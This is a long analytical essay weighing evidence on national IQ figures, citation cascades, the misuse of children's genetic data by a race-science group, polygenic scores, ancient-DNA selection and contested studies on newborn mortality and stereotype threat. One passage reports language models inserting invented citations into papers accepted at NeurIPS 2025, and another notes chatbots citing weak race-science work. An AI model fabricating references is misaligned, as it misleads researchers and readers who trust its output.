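Suppose three countries have true average scores of 95, 90 and 85, but a faulty dataset records them as 95, 80 and 65. The recorded scores correlate perfectly with the true ones, even though the gap between the top and bottom countries has grown from 10 points to 30. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so stretching all the gaps by the same factor or shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change it. A high correlation therefore can't show that a country's average is really 65.

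Warne and Cremieux both know this, and they also compare the levels. When Warne converts the World Bank scores to the British-based IQ scale, 43 of the 164 countries fall below 75. Sub-Saharan Africa averages about 70, almost the same as in Lynn and Becker's IQ-test data, although the two averages cover different sets of countries. Cremieux finds that Lynn's estimates were about five points lower than the World Bank scores imply for sub-Saharan Africa and almost six points higher for South Asia. He argues that a bias in favour of Europeans would not produce this pattern.

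This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because it shows that teams with no connection to Lynn also find very large gaps in test performance. But the results match much better for regions than for single countries, so the regional match is not good support for a figure quoted for one country. Sierra Leone comes last in the World Bank data with a converted score of 58.8, which is extremely low but still almost 14 points above the 45.07 that Google's summary repeated. Lynn and Becker's figure for Cambodia is 26 points higher than the one derived from Gust and colleagues, and their figure for Venezuela is 23 points lower. In that comparison, 15 of the 159 countries differ by at least 10 points.

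### Schooling or ability?

Whether two tests are independent depends on the claim. The World Bank scores are an independent check on the IQ data if the claim is that Ghanaians do worse than Britons on written tests. But they can't independently support the claim that Ghanaians have less innate ability, because bad schools would lower both sets of scores. Adding a third test that also depends on schooling does little to remove this shared error.

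Evidence of bad schooling is plentiful, and some of it comes from the defenders themselves. Warne cites a study of primary school teachers in seven sub-Saharan African countries in which about a quarter couldn't subtract two-digit numbers and almost a third couldn't multiply them. He uses it to argue that very low national scores are realistic. They may well be, but the study also suggests that these teachers' pupils do badly because they are poorly taught. Warne himself cautiously interprets the scores as a measure of how well a country has trained its people to solve abstract problems on tests.

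Cremieux argues that sub-Saharan Africa's low IQ scores are believable because national income predicts them. He estimates the relationship between income and IQ in the rest of the world and uses it to predict an average of 76.8 for the region, compared with 72.0 in the data. That is a fair reply to people who call the scores impossible, but one would also expect this result if poverty lowers scores. Cremieux reports that Lynn, too, expected national IQs to rise with development.

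Cremieux disputes the schooling explanation by pointing out that primary enrolment has risen steeply around the world while the World Bank scores have stayed fairly flat. But enrolment is a poor measure of teaching, and when a country opens its schools to poorer children, its average score can stay flat even if every child learns more than before. He also cites work that uses brain size to estimate the effect of national IQ on economic growth. This method assumes that brain size affects growth only through IQ, and that nothing else, such as childhood nutrition, affects both brain size and growth. He offers little support for either assumption.

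In one of Cremieux's examples, a Ghanaian sample averaged 92.3 on American norms on a test he considers unbiased, while Lynn and Becker's IQ-test average for Ghana is about 62. He rightly objects that the sample was highly educated, with university students making up 57% of it. The 30-point difference could come from selecting able people, from the effects of their education, or from both. The scores alone can't show which, so the example is consistent with either side's position.

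### Stone's reply

In *National IQs (Probably) Aren't Valid* (2025), the demographer Lyman Stone responds to Cremieux, who he admits knows far more about intelligence tests. Stone asks why estimates of a country's IQ vary so much if its IQ is stable. Cambodia's figures come from three samples, all from the capital. The average was about 60 for university students born around 1973, about 80 for university students born around 1992, and about 100 for children born around 2007. Either Cambodians have gained more than a point a year for a generation, which no hereditarian account can explain, or the samples aren't comparable.

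The American data have similar jumps. One sample consists of 582 twins who were not chosen at random, and another of 176 Native American students who had been referred for testing. Stone says the compilers simply average such groups, weighted by size. That is a little unfair, since one of their averages also uses the quality ratings, but no rating can make those two groups representative of Americans. Stone also points out that demographers like him have 776 estimates of Chinese fertility and still consider them unreliable, while the IQ dataset has fewer than 700 estimates for the whole world.

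His criticism seriously weakens the figures for individual countries and any claim about change over time. It weakens the worldwide correlation less, because random errors in the samples would normally lower it, and it is still .811. His argument about growth is also less convincing. He notes that Cambodia's economy grew faster when its new graduates supposedly had an IQ of 60 than when they had one of 80, but too many other things affect growth for a comparison of two five-year periods to prove much. His request that defenders publish estimates for each country over time is reasonable, since readers can't tell from a table that merges decades of testing whether a rise in IQ comes before a rise in income.

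### How citations build authority

Many papers can agree without adding much evidence because they share data, but this doesn't explain why critical papers have so little effect. The best evidence on that question comes from subjects unrelated to race.

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the claim that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed the claim and followed their 675 supporting citations from paper to paper.

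Ten of the papers contained the main experimental data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients, 28 of whom had no affected fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Two of the six critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so other researchers were ignoring papers because of their results rather than because of who wrote them.

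Review articles then multiplied the effect. Greenberg found that 95% of citation chains ran through four reviews by a single research group, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive chains grew 777-fold. Nobody had refuted the neglected critical papers. In a simulation where every supportive statement also mentioned the critical evidence, five of these six papers became authorities too.

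Some authors also cited hypotheses as if they were established facts. In three papers, authors cited one study as confirming the claim, although its researchers had found no β amyloid in three of their five patients. Within ten years, those three citations had grown into 7,848 chains of supportive citations. This process is often called a citation cascade, in which each author relies on the previous one and few check the original data.

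*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) applied Greenberg's method to two of the best-known numbers in farming, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of its fresh water. Puy, Linga and colleagues traced the numbers through 3,693 documents. Only about 1.5% of the documents at the ends of the citation chains contained supporting data, and 60–80% of the chains ended in a document that had no data or didn't mention the number. The oldest source they found for the 40% was a forecast of what would be needed in 2000, and it covered only grain. The most cited source today is a United Nations database whose figures on irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and are almost all filled in from other years.

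The irrigation numbers may still be roughly right. Puy and colleagues put the true shares at 18–50% for crops and 45–90% for water, and both famous figures fall within those ranges. A number can be correct even if a citation cascade has made it look more certain than it is. Likewise, careless copying of the national IQ dataset is not evidence about what a better survey would find.

Language models can now add invented citations to papers. *Dead Science Walking* reports that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found 100 of them in 51 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

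### Do failed replications help?

Papers can keep attracting citations after someone repeats the study and gets a different result. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) studied 80 papers from three large projects that had repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had collected about 153 more citations each than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap didn't close after the failures were made public, and only 12% of the later citations they checked mentioned the failure.

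Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers are more lenient with exciting results. In betting markets run before the repeat experiments, experts predicted well which findings would fail, so specialists could see the weaknesses. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy can't test whether reviewers were more lenient, because they have no data on rejected papers. They also acknowledge that the citation gap is small and not significant in the psychology project alone.

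Later work is more encouraging. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) compared citations to 228 psychology papers before and after each failed to replicate, which avoids comparing exciting papers with dull ones. After the failure, a paper received about 14% fewer citations than its earlier record predicted, and the shortfall grew with time. Broader criticism of psychology's methods might explain some of the drop, since the papers to repeat were not chosen at random. Both studies can be right because a famous paper can lose 14% of its expected citations and still have more than an obscure paper that replicated.

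A 14% drop is modest for papers that failed a direct test, and a dataset is harder to test directly than an experiment. Critics have to re-analyse Lynn's table country by country, as Wicherts did for Africa, rather than repeat a study with a new group of students. A researcher who only wants a column of IQ figures may never come across the critics' work.

### Small circles

A cascade needs fewer people in a small field. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* mapped research on whether chlorinated pools give children asthma, and found that five of the six most cited researchers worked in the same group. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern among surgeons who remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. In a network of 51 follow-up studies and the papers they cited, the surgeons cited one another heavily, but an article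 questioning whether the operation works received only two citations.

Journals can also concentrate citations. *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* searched for authors who receive suspiciously many citations from a few sources. In the most extreme case, 73 papers each cited one man's work at least 17 times, and 72 of them appeared in the same journal. The study does not judge anyone guilty, and such patterns can have innocent causes, since specialists in a narrow subject have few colleagues to cite.

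Nobody seems to have mapped research on race and IQ in this way, so how much of its support circulates within a small group is unknown. There are signs that much of it does. Lynn, for example, published the Somali study in a journal whose editorial board he sat on. In 2010 he and Gerhard Meisenberg published an article in the journal *Intelligence* defending the validity of national IQs. In *ChatGPT Recommends Retraction of Racist Article in the Journal "Intelligence"*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack says the article counted a correlation with skin colour as evidence that the figures were valid. He calls this circular, because the correlation supports the figures only for someone who already believes that darker-skinned people are less intelligent. He says the article has been cited around 80 times, with many of the citations uncritical. His post relies on ChatGPT's verdict that the journal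 should retract the article, which adds nothing to the case, but the objection about circularity is sound without it.

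## How did children's genetic data become papers on race and IQ?

Retraction Watch notes that Bryan Pesta co-wrote one of the 174 papers on Sear's list, a 2019 article about national IQ and a graduate admissions exam. Pesta was then a tenured professor at Cleveland State University in Ohio. That year, he and three colleagues also published a paper that used much richer data, the DNA and test results of thousands of American children. A dataset with DNA and a test score for every child appears able to separate the effects of genes from those of schooling, which national averages can't do.

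McIntire's New York Times article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (January 2026) revealed how the group had obtained such data. It reported that the group's members had produced at least 16 papers claiming biological evidence for racial differences in intelligence. The children had taken part in two studies. The Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort covers about 9,500 young people, and the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 11,000 across the United States since 2015. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, stores both datasets. Outside researchers can use the data if they hold a suitable post, their institution vouches for them and they state what they will study.

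### Three requests and a paper

John Fuerst, a graduate student, didn't qualify for access. In March 2018 he emailed Pesta that a study of sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get the data for work on race. Judge Helene White (2025), in *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ*, the appeals court's opinion on Pesta's later lawsuit, set out what he then told the NIH:

| Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
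| April 2018 | To test whether the sexes differ in general cognitive ability |
| July 2018 | To test whether ancestry predicts mental health |
| September 2018 | To compare ways of building polygenic scores for schooling or intelligence, and for schizophrenia, in different ethnic groups |

Pesta was more open with his university, Cleveland State. Eight days before the third request, he applied for a paid sabbatical to estimate people's ancestry and see whether it predicted their cognitive ability, and the university approved the application.

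The paper, "Global Ancestry and Cognitive Ability", appeared in August 2019 in *Psych*, an online journal that Pesta edited. His co-authors were Fuerst, Emil Kirkegaard and Jordan Lasker, who blogs as Cremieux. Two of the four have also defended the national IQ dataset. The team reported that among people of mixed ancestry, those with more European ancestry did better on cognitive tests, and proposed that genes partly explain the gap between groups. The day before publication, Pesta renewed his second request without mentioning the paper, which the journal had already accepted.

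In September 2019, after the geneticist Kevin Bird and others complained, the NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the Philadelphia data. About a year later, while its investigation was still open, the agency approved his request for the ABCD data. McIntire asked why and got no answer.

The NIH found in May 2021 that Pesta had broken its rules. He had done research that his second request didn't describe and had failed to report the 2019 paper. He had also uploaded the children's genetic data without permission to a Dutch web service that predicts skin, hair and eye colour. The agency barred him from its genetic data for three years, its harshest penalty up to then. It later faulted him because Fuerst apparently still had some of the data and refused to destroy it.

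### The dismissal and the academic-freedom argument

Cleveland State's investigators concluded that Pesta had used and published restricted data without permission, skipped a required ethics review, and spent money from an outside foundation without the university's approval. He and Fuerst ran the foundation, which had received tens of thousands of dollars from the Pioneer Fund. A second panel, which included union officials, agreed unanimously that dismissal was justified, and the university fired him in February 2022.

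Pesta sued, arguing that the university had really punished him for his conclusions. His lawyer, Kelly, makes that argument in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to the petition, the third request covered intelligence and ancestry, and both the NIH and the university kept renewing Pesta's access for more than a year after the complaints. Kelly calls the Dutch upload Pesta's only real mistake, and a minor one, and notes that nobody tried to show he had falsified his results. The petition asks the court to protect professors at public universities unless they knowingly or recklessly publish falsehoods.

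The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected Pesta's case in November 2025. White wrote that the third request proposed a comparison of methods, while the paper drew conclusions about the causes of racial differences. She acknowledged one or two procedural shortcomings in the university's investigation. The investigators apparently never passed Pesta's questions to the witnesses, and one investigator had pushed for stronger language calling his research unethical. But she found no evidence that the paper's content motivated the dismissal and concluded that the university would have fired him for the misconduct anyway.

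Pesta has a fair complaint about the renewals, which made the oversight look careless. But the sabbatical counts against him, because he had told the university plainly what he wanted to study and it had not objected. The petition also does little to explain why he analysed children's genetic data on a home computer after promising to use a university laptop.

Bloomberg Law's *Professor Loses Appeal Over Firing for Racial IQ Gap Article* (2025) says the ruling clarifies the balance between academic speech and discipline for research misconduct. But the appeals court left open the hardest question about academic freedom, which is whether the university could have fired Pesta for the paper itself. The trial judge had said it probably could have, since the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their jobs.

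### What the ABCD scientists dispute

The scientists who run ABCD agree that Pesta misled the NIH, but they object to parts of the newspaper's account. In the ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, they complain that the Times credited Pesta with 16 articles based on ABCD data when he had published none. But McIntire attributes the 16 papers to the whole group and doesn't say how many used ABCD rather than Philadelphia data, so the correction helps anyone who assumed that all 16 used ABCD data.

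They also deny that they failed to keep the data safe. The ABCD Study told families that nobody had exposed names, addresses or birthdays, and that the problem was improper sharing and analysis. That distinction matters for the children's privacy, but it is less comforting to parents who consented to research on brain development. Several of them told McIntire they would never have agreed if they had known the data would be used this way.

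ABCD's leaders had chosen not to tell the families. They say they didn't want to amplify the material, much of which was on blogs and other outlets with small audiences. This was reasonable early on, but some of the claims later reached a large audience. In June 2025, Lasker posted a chart about race and brain size on X that cited ABCD as its source, and the post drew 670,000 views. ABCD says it is now talking to families.

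Pesta denies misleading the NIH and told McIntire that he wants to improve Black Americans' lives by finding the cause of IQ gaps. In *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, Derrington sees the case as a warning that open science relies on values that some users of the data don't share. Even if every permission had been in order, the papers would still need to show that genes cause the gap.

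### What a polygenic score measures

A polygenic score begins with a genome-wide association study. Researchers take a large group of people, test genetic variants across the genome one by one, and estimate how much a trait changes, on average, with each copy of a variant. The score adds up these estimates for one person:

polygenic score = (effect of variant 1 × copies carried) + (effect of variant 2 × copies carried) + …

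Each person carries zero, one or two copies of a variant. Thousands of variants contribute to a trait such as years of schooling, and almost all have tiny effects.

Most variants in a polygenic score are only markers, which predict the trait because they tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that affects it. Suppose the nearby variant adds one point to a test score. In the population where researchers built the polygenic score, 90% of chromosomes with the marker also carry that variant, as do 10% of chromosomes without the marker. The marker then appears to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. In a population with a different history, the percentages might be 60 and 40. The marker would be worth only 0.2 points there, but the polygenic score would still count it as 0.8.

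This is one reason scores predict less well outside the ancestry group in which researchers built them. Studies of Europeans also miss variants that are rare in Europe but common elsewhere, and a variant's effect can depend on the environment. If a marker is more common in one population than another, their average scores will differ even if the variant that affects the trait is equally common in both. Comparing the averages of two populations is therefore riskier than comparing two people within one of them. Pesta knew of the general problem, since he cited "significant concern" about how well scores work across ethnic groups in his third request. In September 2019 he told the NIH that he had not yet written up his work on how best to build the scores.

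Scores can also pick up effects that aren't genetic. People whose ancestors lived in different places differ in many harmless variants, a pattern geneticists call population structure, and they often differ in diet, income and schooling too. If a study doesn't fully correct for population structure, harmless variants will seem to influence any trait that diet, income or schooling affects. The geneticist Alexander Gusev recounts a well-known example in *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*. Researchers had reported recent natural selection on height, but re-analyses in 2019 showed that uncorrected structure explained all or nearly all of the evidence.

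Parenting creates a similar problem. Parents' genes can influence how they raise their children, and children inherit half of each parent's genes. In an ordinary study, a variant that makes parents read aloud more would therefore look like one that makes children cleverer. Researchers can separate these effects by studying relatives, but family samples are much smaller.

### What ancestry share can show

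The 2019 paper relied on ancestry share, the proportion of a person's genome that matches populations from a given region. African Americans vary in how much European ancestry they have. Hereditarians reason that if genes explain part of the gap, people with more European ancestry should score higher, even among those who all identify as Black. The test is a regression, which fits a line through the data:

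test score = constant + b × ancestry share + c × parents' education + error

The number b is the expected difference in score between someone with no European ancestry and someone with only European ancestry, if their parents had the same education. It combines everything else that varies with ancestry, whether genetic or not. For the Philadelphia children, the group had no measure of family background other than the parents' education, so income, employment and wealth were all missing. If b picks up one such missing factor, then:

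estimated b = genetic effect + (effect of the missing factor × its change with ancestry share)

Suppose the genetic effect is zero, and one standard deviation of better living conditions adds five points. If conditions improve by one standard deviation from no European ancestry to full European ancestry, the regression will give a b of five. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

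The researchers also needed to account for discrimination. The Philadelphia data didn't record what the children looked like, so they used the Dutch service to predict skin, hair and eye colour from 41 genetic variants. A measure of colour lets researchers check whether ancestry still predicts scores among children with similar skin. But the predictions contain errors, and any effect of colour they miss can end up in b. Discrimination also works through racial identity and through where earlier generations could live and study, so adjusting for skin tone removes only part of its effect.

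Regressions like this have some value. If a large, well-measured sample showed no link between ancestry share and scores, a strong genetic explanation would be hard to defend. Hereditarians predicted a positive link, but anyone who thinks that advantages follow ancestry would predict one too. Comparing full siblings would be a better test, because they differ in ancestry share by chance while growing up in the same home. Those differences are small, so such a study would need a great many pairs, and strangers and teachers might still treat a darker sibling differently.

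In the lawsuit, the university's expert said that correlational analysis, unlike regression, doesn't claim to establish a cause. This distinction helped show that the paper had gone beyond the third request, but regression alone doesn't establish a cause either. Gusev told McIntire that the group's approach was "playacting at doing science", because the group looked for a match with a favoured hypothesis and didn't seriously consider the caveats. Hakon Hakonarson, who co-led the Philadelphia study, said the data didn't support the paper's conclusions.

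### Heritability and the gap between groups

Hereditarians also argue from heritability. But a trait can be highly heritable within each of two groups while the gap between them comes from the environment, as with the seeds sown in good and bad soil.

IQ scores rose by about 14 points over fifty years, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Genes can't have changed enough in that time to explain the rise, even if they explain half the variation in scores within each generation.

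The hereditarian reply, which goes back to Arthur Jensen, is a serious one. High heritability within groups leaves less variation for the environment to explain, so a purely environmental gap requires a large difference in environments:

environmental gap needed = gap in test scores ÷ √(1 − h²)

Here the gap in test scores is in standard deviations of IQ, and the result is in standard deviations of environmental quality. If h² is 0.5, a 15-point gap requires environments to differ by 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person in the lower-scoring group would have a worse environment than about 92% of the other group. If h² is 0.8, the difference is 2.2 standard deviations and the share is almost 99%. Hereditarians find that implausible and ask their critics to name the cause.

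The formula assumes that groups differ in the same kinds of environment that vary within each group. But segregation and discrimination can affect nearly everyone in one group and hardly anyone in the other, so a study within either group would barely detect them. The Flynn effect is also an example of an environmental gap as large as the formula requires. Some hereditarians answer that the rise in scores is not a rise in general intelligence. If they are right, test scores can differ by 14 points without a matching difference in intelligence, and the same could be true of a gap between groups.

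However, critics shouldn't treat a genetic difference of exactly zero as the natural starting point, because genetic variants become more or less common by chance, a process called genetic drift. Under drift alone, a population's average for a trait typically differs from the worldwide average by √(2F) genetic standard deviations, where F is the share of genetic variation that lies between populations. If F is between 0.04 and 0.1 and heritability is one half, that is roughly three to five IQ points. But drift is equally likely to raise or lower the average, so it gives no reason to expect any genetic difference to be in the same direction as the measured gap.

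### Sixteen papers on the same children

The group's 16 papers amount to far fewer than 16 independent studies, because they are likely to share the same errors. Pesta himself described two of them as "conceptually equivalent". Both used Philadelphia data and ran the same key analyses, one on African American participants and the other on Hispanic participants. If the missing information on income and wealth biased the first paper, it probably biased the second as well.

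ABCD is a separate sample, so a matching result there is a useful test of whether the Philadelphia result was due to chance. It is a weaker test of the cause, because both samples consist of American children and any link between ancestry and advantage in the United States would affect both.

Splitting a sample into small groups also makes the average for each group less precise. In 2023 Fuerst ranked ethnic groups of ten-year-olds in ABCD by average IQ, including groups of 24 Vietnamese children and 17 Pacific Islanders. Even if those children were random samples, the margins of error would be about six points for the Vietnamese children and seven for the Pacific Islanders. An average from 17 children is very weak evidence about Pacific Islanders in general.

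Pesta, Kirkegaard and Fuerst cited their own analyses of the children's data in later papers suggesting that Black people earn less because they are less intelligent. A Substack article cited one of these papers, an online magazine picked up the article, and chatbots now cite some of the group's work. *Race, genetics and pseudoscience* (2019), an explainer published soon after the Philadelphia paper, warned about this kind of material, which uses technical-looking charts and tables to make weak arguments about race and intelligence look scientific.

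### The ancient-genome study

Better genetic research can end up in the same argument. In April 2026 *Nature* published *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, a study from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and its neighbours in the Near East. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for directional selection, in which a genetic variant steadily becomes more or less common because it affects survival or reproduction.

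Migration was the main difficulty because newcomers can make thousands of variants more or less common without any selection. For each variant, the researchers first predicted its frequency from how closely the individuals were related, then tested whether knowing when people had lived improved the prediction. They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%. But directional selection accounted for only about 2% of all changes in frequency. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* gives the same figure.

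The researchers also calculated polygenic scores for the ancient people, using effects measured in living Europeans. Over ten thousand years, the average score for intelligence-test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for household income rose by 1.12 and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Most of the selection happened more than 2,000 years ago.

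Because population structure had biased earlier studies of height, Akbari and colleagues checked for it carefully. Their correction eliminated a highly significant trend in the height score (P rose from 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ to 0.21). For years of schooling, they repeated the tests with effects measured in East Asians, whose population structure is unrelated to that of West Eurasians, and found the signal again. This is strong evidence that the schooling result is not just a product of European population structure.

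The check using families gave weaker evidence. All three tests of the child's own variants suggested selection for the schooling score, with P values between 0.016 and 0.029. But the researchers checked 34 traits this way, and none of these results would remain significant after correcting for that number. They found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume.

If a polygenic score explained 10% of the variation in IQ test results today, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would correspond to about 3.5 IQ points, much less than a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in IQ. The full genetic change could be larger, because the score misses many variants, or smaller, if some of the effects attributed to the variants come from family environment. Selection did not act on test results or salaries, since nobody could read for most of the period. The variants linked to higher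 scores overlap heavily with those linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured a different trait.

### How commentators read it

The study examined how West Eurasians changed over time. It didn't compare them with Africans, East Asians or anyone else, so it can't show whether selection made populations differ in intelligence. If the same pressures raised the same scores by the same amount elsewhere, they would have created no gap.

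Some commentators went further. Kirkegaard, a co-author of the Philadelphia paper, promoted an early version in *Overwhelming evidence of recent evolution in West Eurasians*, whose subtitle says that selection favoured higher intelligence in prehistoric Europe. In 2024 the columnist Andrew Sullivan used the same version in an argument about race. *Andrew Sullivan on the ideological erosion of science* (2024), a reply on the blog Why Evolution Is True, accepted the finding but objected that selection within one population doesn't show that differences between populations are genetic. That objection is correct and also applies to the final paper.

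Quillette's *Selective Pressure, Selective Silence* (2026) is more careful in places, describing the paper as cautious and popular racial categories as crude. It also correctly says that the findings contradict the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who said in 2000 that humans hadn't changed biologically for 40,000 years. But it argues that local pressures, rather than a uniform global process, shaped recent evolution, and that this could mean human groups are diverging. A study of one region can't show whether those pressures were local or global, and the researchers looked for variants whose frequency changed in the same direction across all of West Eurasia.

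People who were simply enthusiastic made smaller errors. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* introduces an interview with Reich by saying that the predictor of cognitive performance rose by roughly a full standard deviation, but the paper's figure for intelligence is 0.74. A forum post that borrows the paper's title, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, says the intelligence score increased "steadily", although the trend fades after about 2,000 years ago. The summary of Zimmer's New York Times report, *Nature Is Still Molding Human Genes, Study Finds* (2026), gives only the main finding, that selection continued to shape hundreds of genes.

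Akbari and colleagues want to apply the method to other parts of the world to learn which patterns of selection are shared. Reich expects to find that similar pressures acted on some of the same traits in many human groups.

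## Do claims favoured by different political camps spread in the same way?

Some claims about groups on subjects other than race and IQ have also spread further than their evidence justified. A study of Black newborns and a theory about stereotypes and test scores have been popular mainly on the American left, while a study of police shootings was popular mainly on the right. Other researchers have since tested all three.

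### Black newborns and their doctors

In 2020 Brad Greenwood and three colleagues published a study of 1.8 million births in Florida hospitals in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The hospital records identified each newborn's doctor but not the doctor's race, so the team looked for photographs of the doctors online. About 0.3% of White newborns died in hospital, whatever the race of their doctor. Among Black newborns, 0.9% died under White doctors and 0.4% under Black doctors.

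The team then fitted a regression:

chance of death = constant + a × (Black newborn) + b × (Black doctor) + c × (Black newborn with Black doctor) + controls

The number c is the change in a Black newborn's risk of dying associated with having a Black doctor, beyond any change for White newborns. It was −0.49 percentage points without controls, and shrank to −0.13 points once Greenwood's team allowed for insurance, date, hospital, the individual doctor and the 65 most common diagnoses. An effect of that size would still prevent about one in six deaths among Black newborns. The team warned that they might have missed another factor, although paediatricians had told them that newborns go to whichever doctor is on call, almost at random.

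In *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality* (2024), George Borjas, a Harvard economist, and Robert VerBruggen, of the right-leaning think tank the Manhattan Institute, identified very low birth weight as such a factor. They first reproduced the published results almost exactly, using a file of doctors' races that Greenwood's team gave them. The 65 diagnoses included nappy rash but not a birth weight below 1,500 grams, because hospitals record that condition under 30 different codes, each too rare to make the list. In 2007, 3.3% of Black newborns in the United States were that small, but they accounted for 81% of Black newborn deaths.

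In Florida, 3.4% of Black newborns treated by White doctors had a very low birth weight, compared with 1.4% of those treated by Black doctors. Birth weight is therefore a confounder, a factor that affects the outcome and also differs between the groups being compared. The example below applies those percentages to 10,000 Black newborns under each group of doctors. It assumes that all the doctors are equally good, so 18.2% of very small babies and 0.2% of the others die whoever treats them. The 18-point difference between those rates is close to the real one.

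| | White doctors | Black doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very small babies | 340 | 140 |
| Deaths among them | 62 | 25 |
| Other babies | 9,660 | 9,860 |
| Deaths among them | 19 | 20 |
| All deaths | 81 | 45 |

White doctors' patients have 36 more deaths per 10,000, even though the doctors are equally skilled. That gap of 0.36 percentage points is about three-quarters of the raw 0.49-point gap in the Florida data.

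When Borjas and VerBruggen replaced the 65 diagnoses with a single indicator of very low birth weight, the fully adjusted estimate fell from −0.13 to −0.03 points, which was not statistically different from zero. With all 30 codes, the estimate was −0.01. Adjusting for weight can't hide the effect of care after birth, because hospital staff record it at birth.

The margin of error includes a benefit of up to about 0.11 points, so the re-analysis doesn't prove that the doctor's race makes no difference. But it removes the main evidence that Black doctors save Black newborns' lives, and that finding now looks discredited. Patients may benefit in other ways from having a doctor of their own race. Black Health, a health website, cites a randomised trial in Oakland that supports an effect on the use of preventive care.

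### "More than doubles"

The University of Minnesota, where one of the 2020 study's authors worked, said in its publicity that the reduction in mortality would correspond to preventing about 1,400 deaths a year nationally. That figure assumes that Black doctors halve the mortality gap between Black and White newborns. The study's fully adjusted estimate would give about half as many.

In July 2022 the Association of American Medical Colleges and other groups cited the study in a Supreme Court brief on race-conscious university admissions. They wrote that for high-risk Black newborns, a Black doctor was "tantamount to a miracle drug" that more than doubled the chance of survival. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson repeated the doubling claim in her June 2023 dissent from the court's ruling against such admissions.

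The claim is impossible. The Washington Examiner notes that 99.1% of the Black newborns survived with White doctors and 99.6% with Black doctors, and a survival rate of 99.1% cannot double. The raw death rate was roughly half as high with Black doctors. The lawyer Ted Frank made a similar objection in the Wall Street Journal the week after the ruling, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ted Frank on Justice Jackson's Dubious Claim about Infant Mortality*.

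Eight days after the dissent, Franklin (2023), the lawyer for the groups behind the brief, wrote to the court to clarify the statement. He acknowledged that survival and mortality are not interchangeable, and suggested saying that a Black doctor more than halves Black newborns' likelihood of death "as compared to White newborns". This was more accurate, but the 58% reduction he cited was in the gap between Black and White newborns' death rates, and it came from a model that didn't adjust for the individual doctor. With that adjustment, the reduction was 39%. He also gave the death rate for Black newborns under White doctors as the rate for all Black newborns. He maintained that the study strongly supported Jackson's wider point that diversity saves lives.

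### Stereotype threat

In 1995 the psychologists Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave Black and White students at Stanford a difficult verbal test. When they presented it as a measure of ability, Black students did worse than White students with similar scores on the SAT, a university entrance test. When they presented it as a problem-solving exercise, most of that difference disappeared. In another experiment, asking students to state their race beforehand lowered Black students' scores.

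Steele and Aronson attributed their results to what they called stereotype threat, the risk of confirming a negative stereotype about one's group. Because they adjusted for SAT scores, the results didn't show that removing the threat would close the ordinary gap in test scores, though a reader could easily think they did.

Many later studies reported the same effect, especially among women taking mathematics tests. Publication bias may explain much of this agreement. In a well-known 2005 experiment, Johns, Schmader and Martens found that stereotype threat lowered the scores of 45 women by 0.82 standard deviations. With so few participants, an effect must reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results from studies of that size, every published effect will be large, even if the true effect is zero.

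Replication Index's *Hidden figures* (2017) describes how little attention some null results received. In two studies at real testing sessions, Stricker and Ward asked some people about their gender or ethnicity before the test and others afterwards. Their 2004 article on these studies had only 52 citations.

Preregistration is a remedy for publication bias. Researchers publish their plan before collecting data, and in a registered report the journal accepts the study before anyone knows the result. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018), in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, tested 2,064 Dutch pupils this way and found no effect of stereotype threat among girls. Wicherts also led the re-analysis of Lynn's African samples, so his criticism has not favoured one political side.

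The largest check of the 2005 experiment, *Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt and colleagues, 2026), combined eight direct replications, with 1,502 participants in total. Among the 822 women, the effect was −0.006 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.14. That rules out anything close to the original −0.82. Women scored 0.37 standard deviations below men, but the threat did not widen the gap.

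Good evidence about race is scarcer. Alston, Darity and colleagues ran experiments at a historically Black university and found no effect, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a White man. This result is useful but not decisive, because students may feel the stereotype least at a university where most people are Black.

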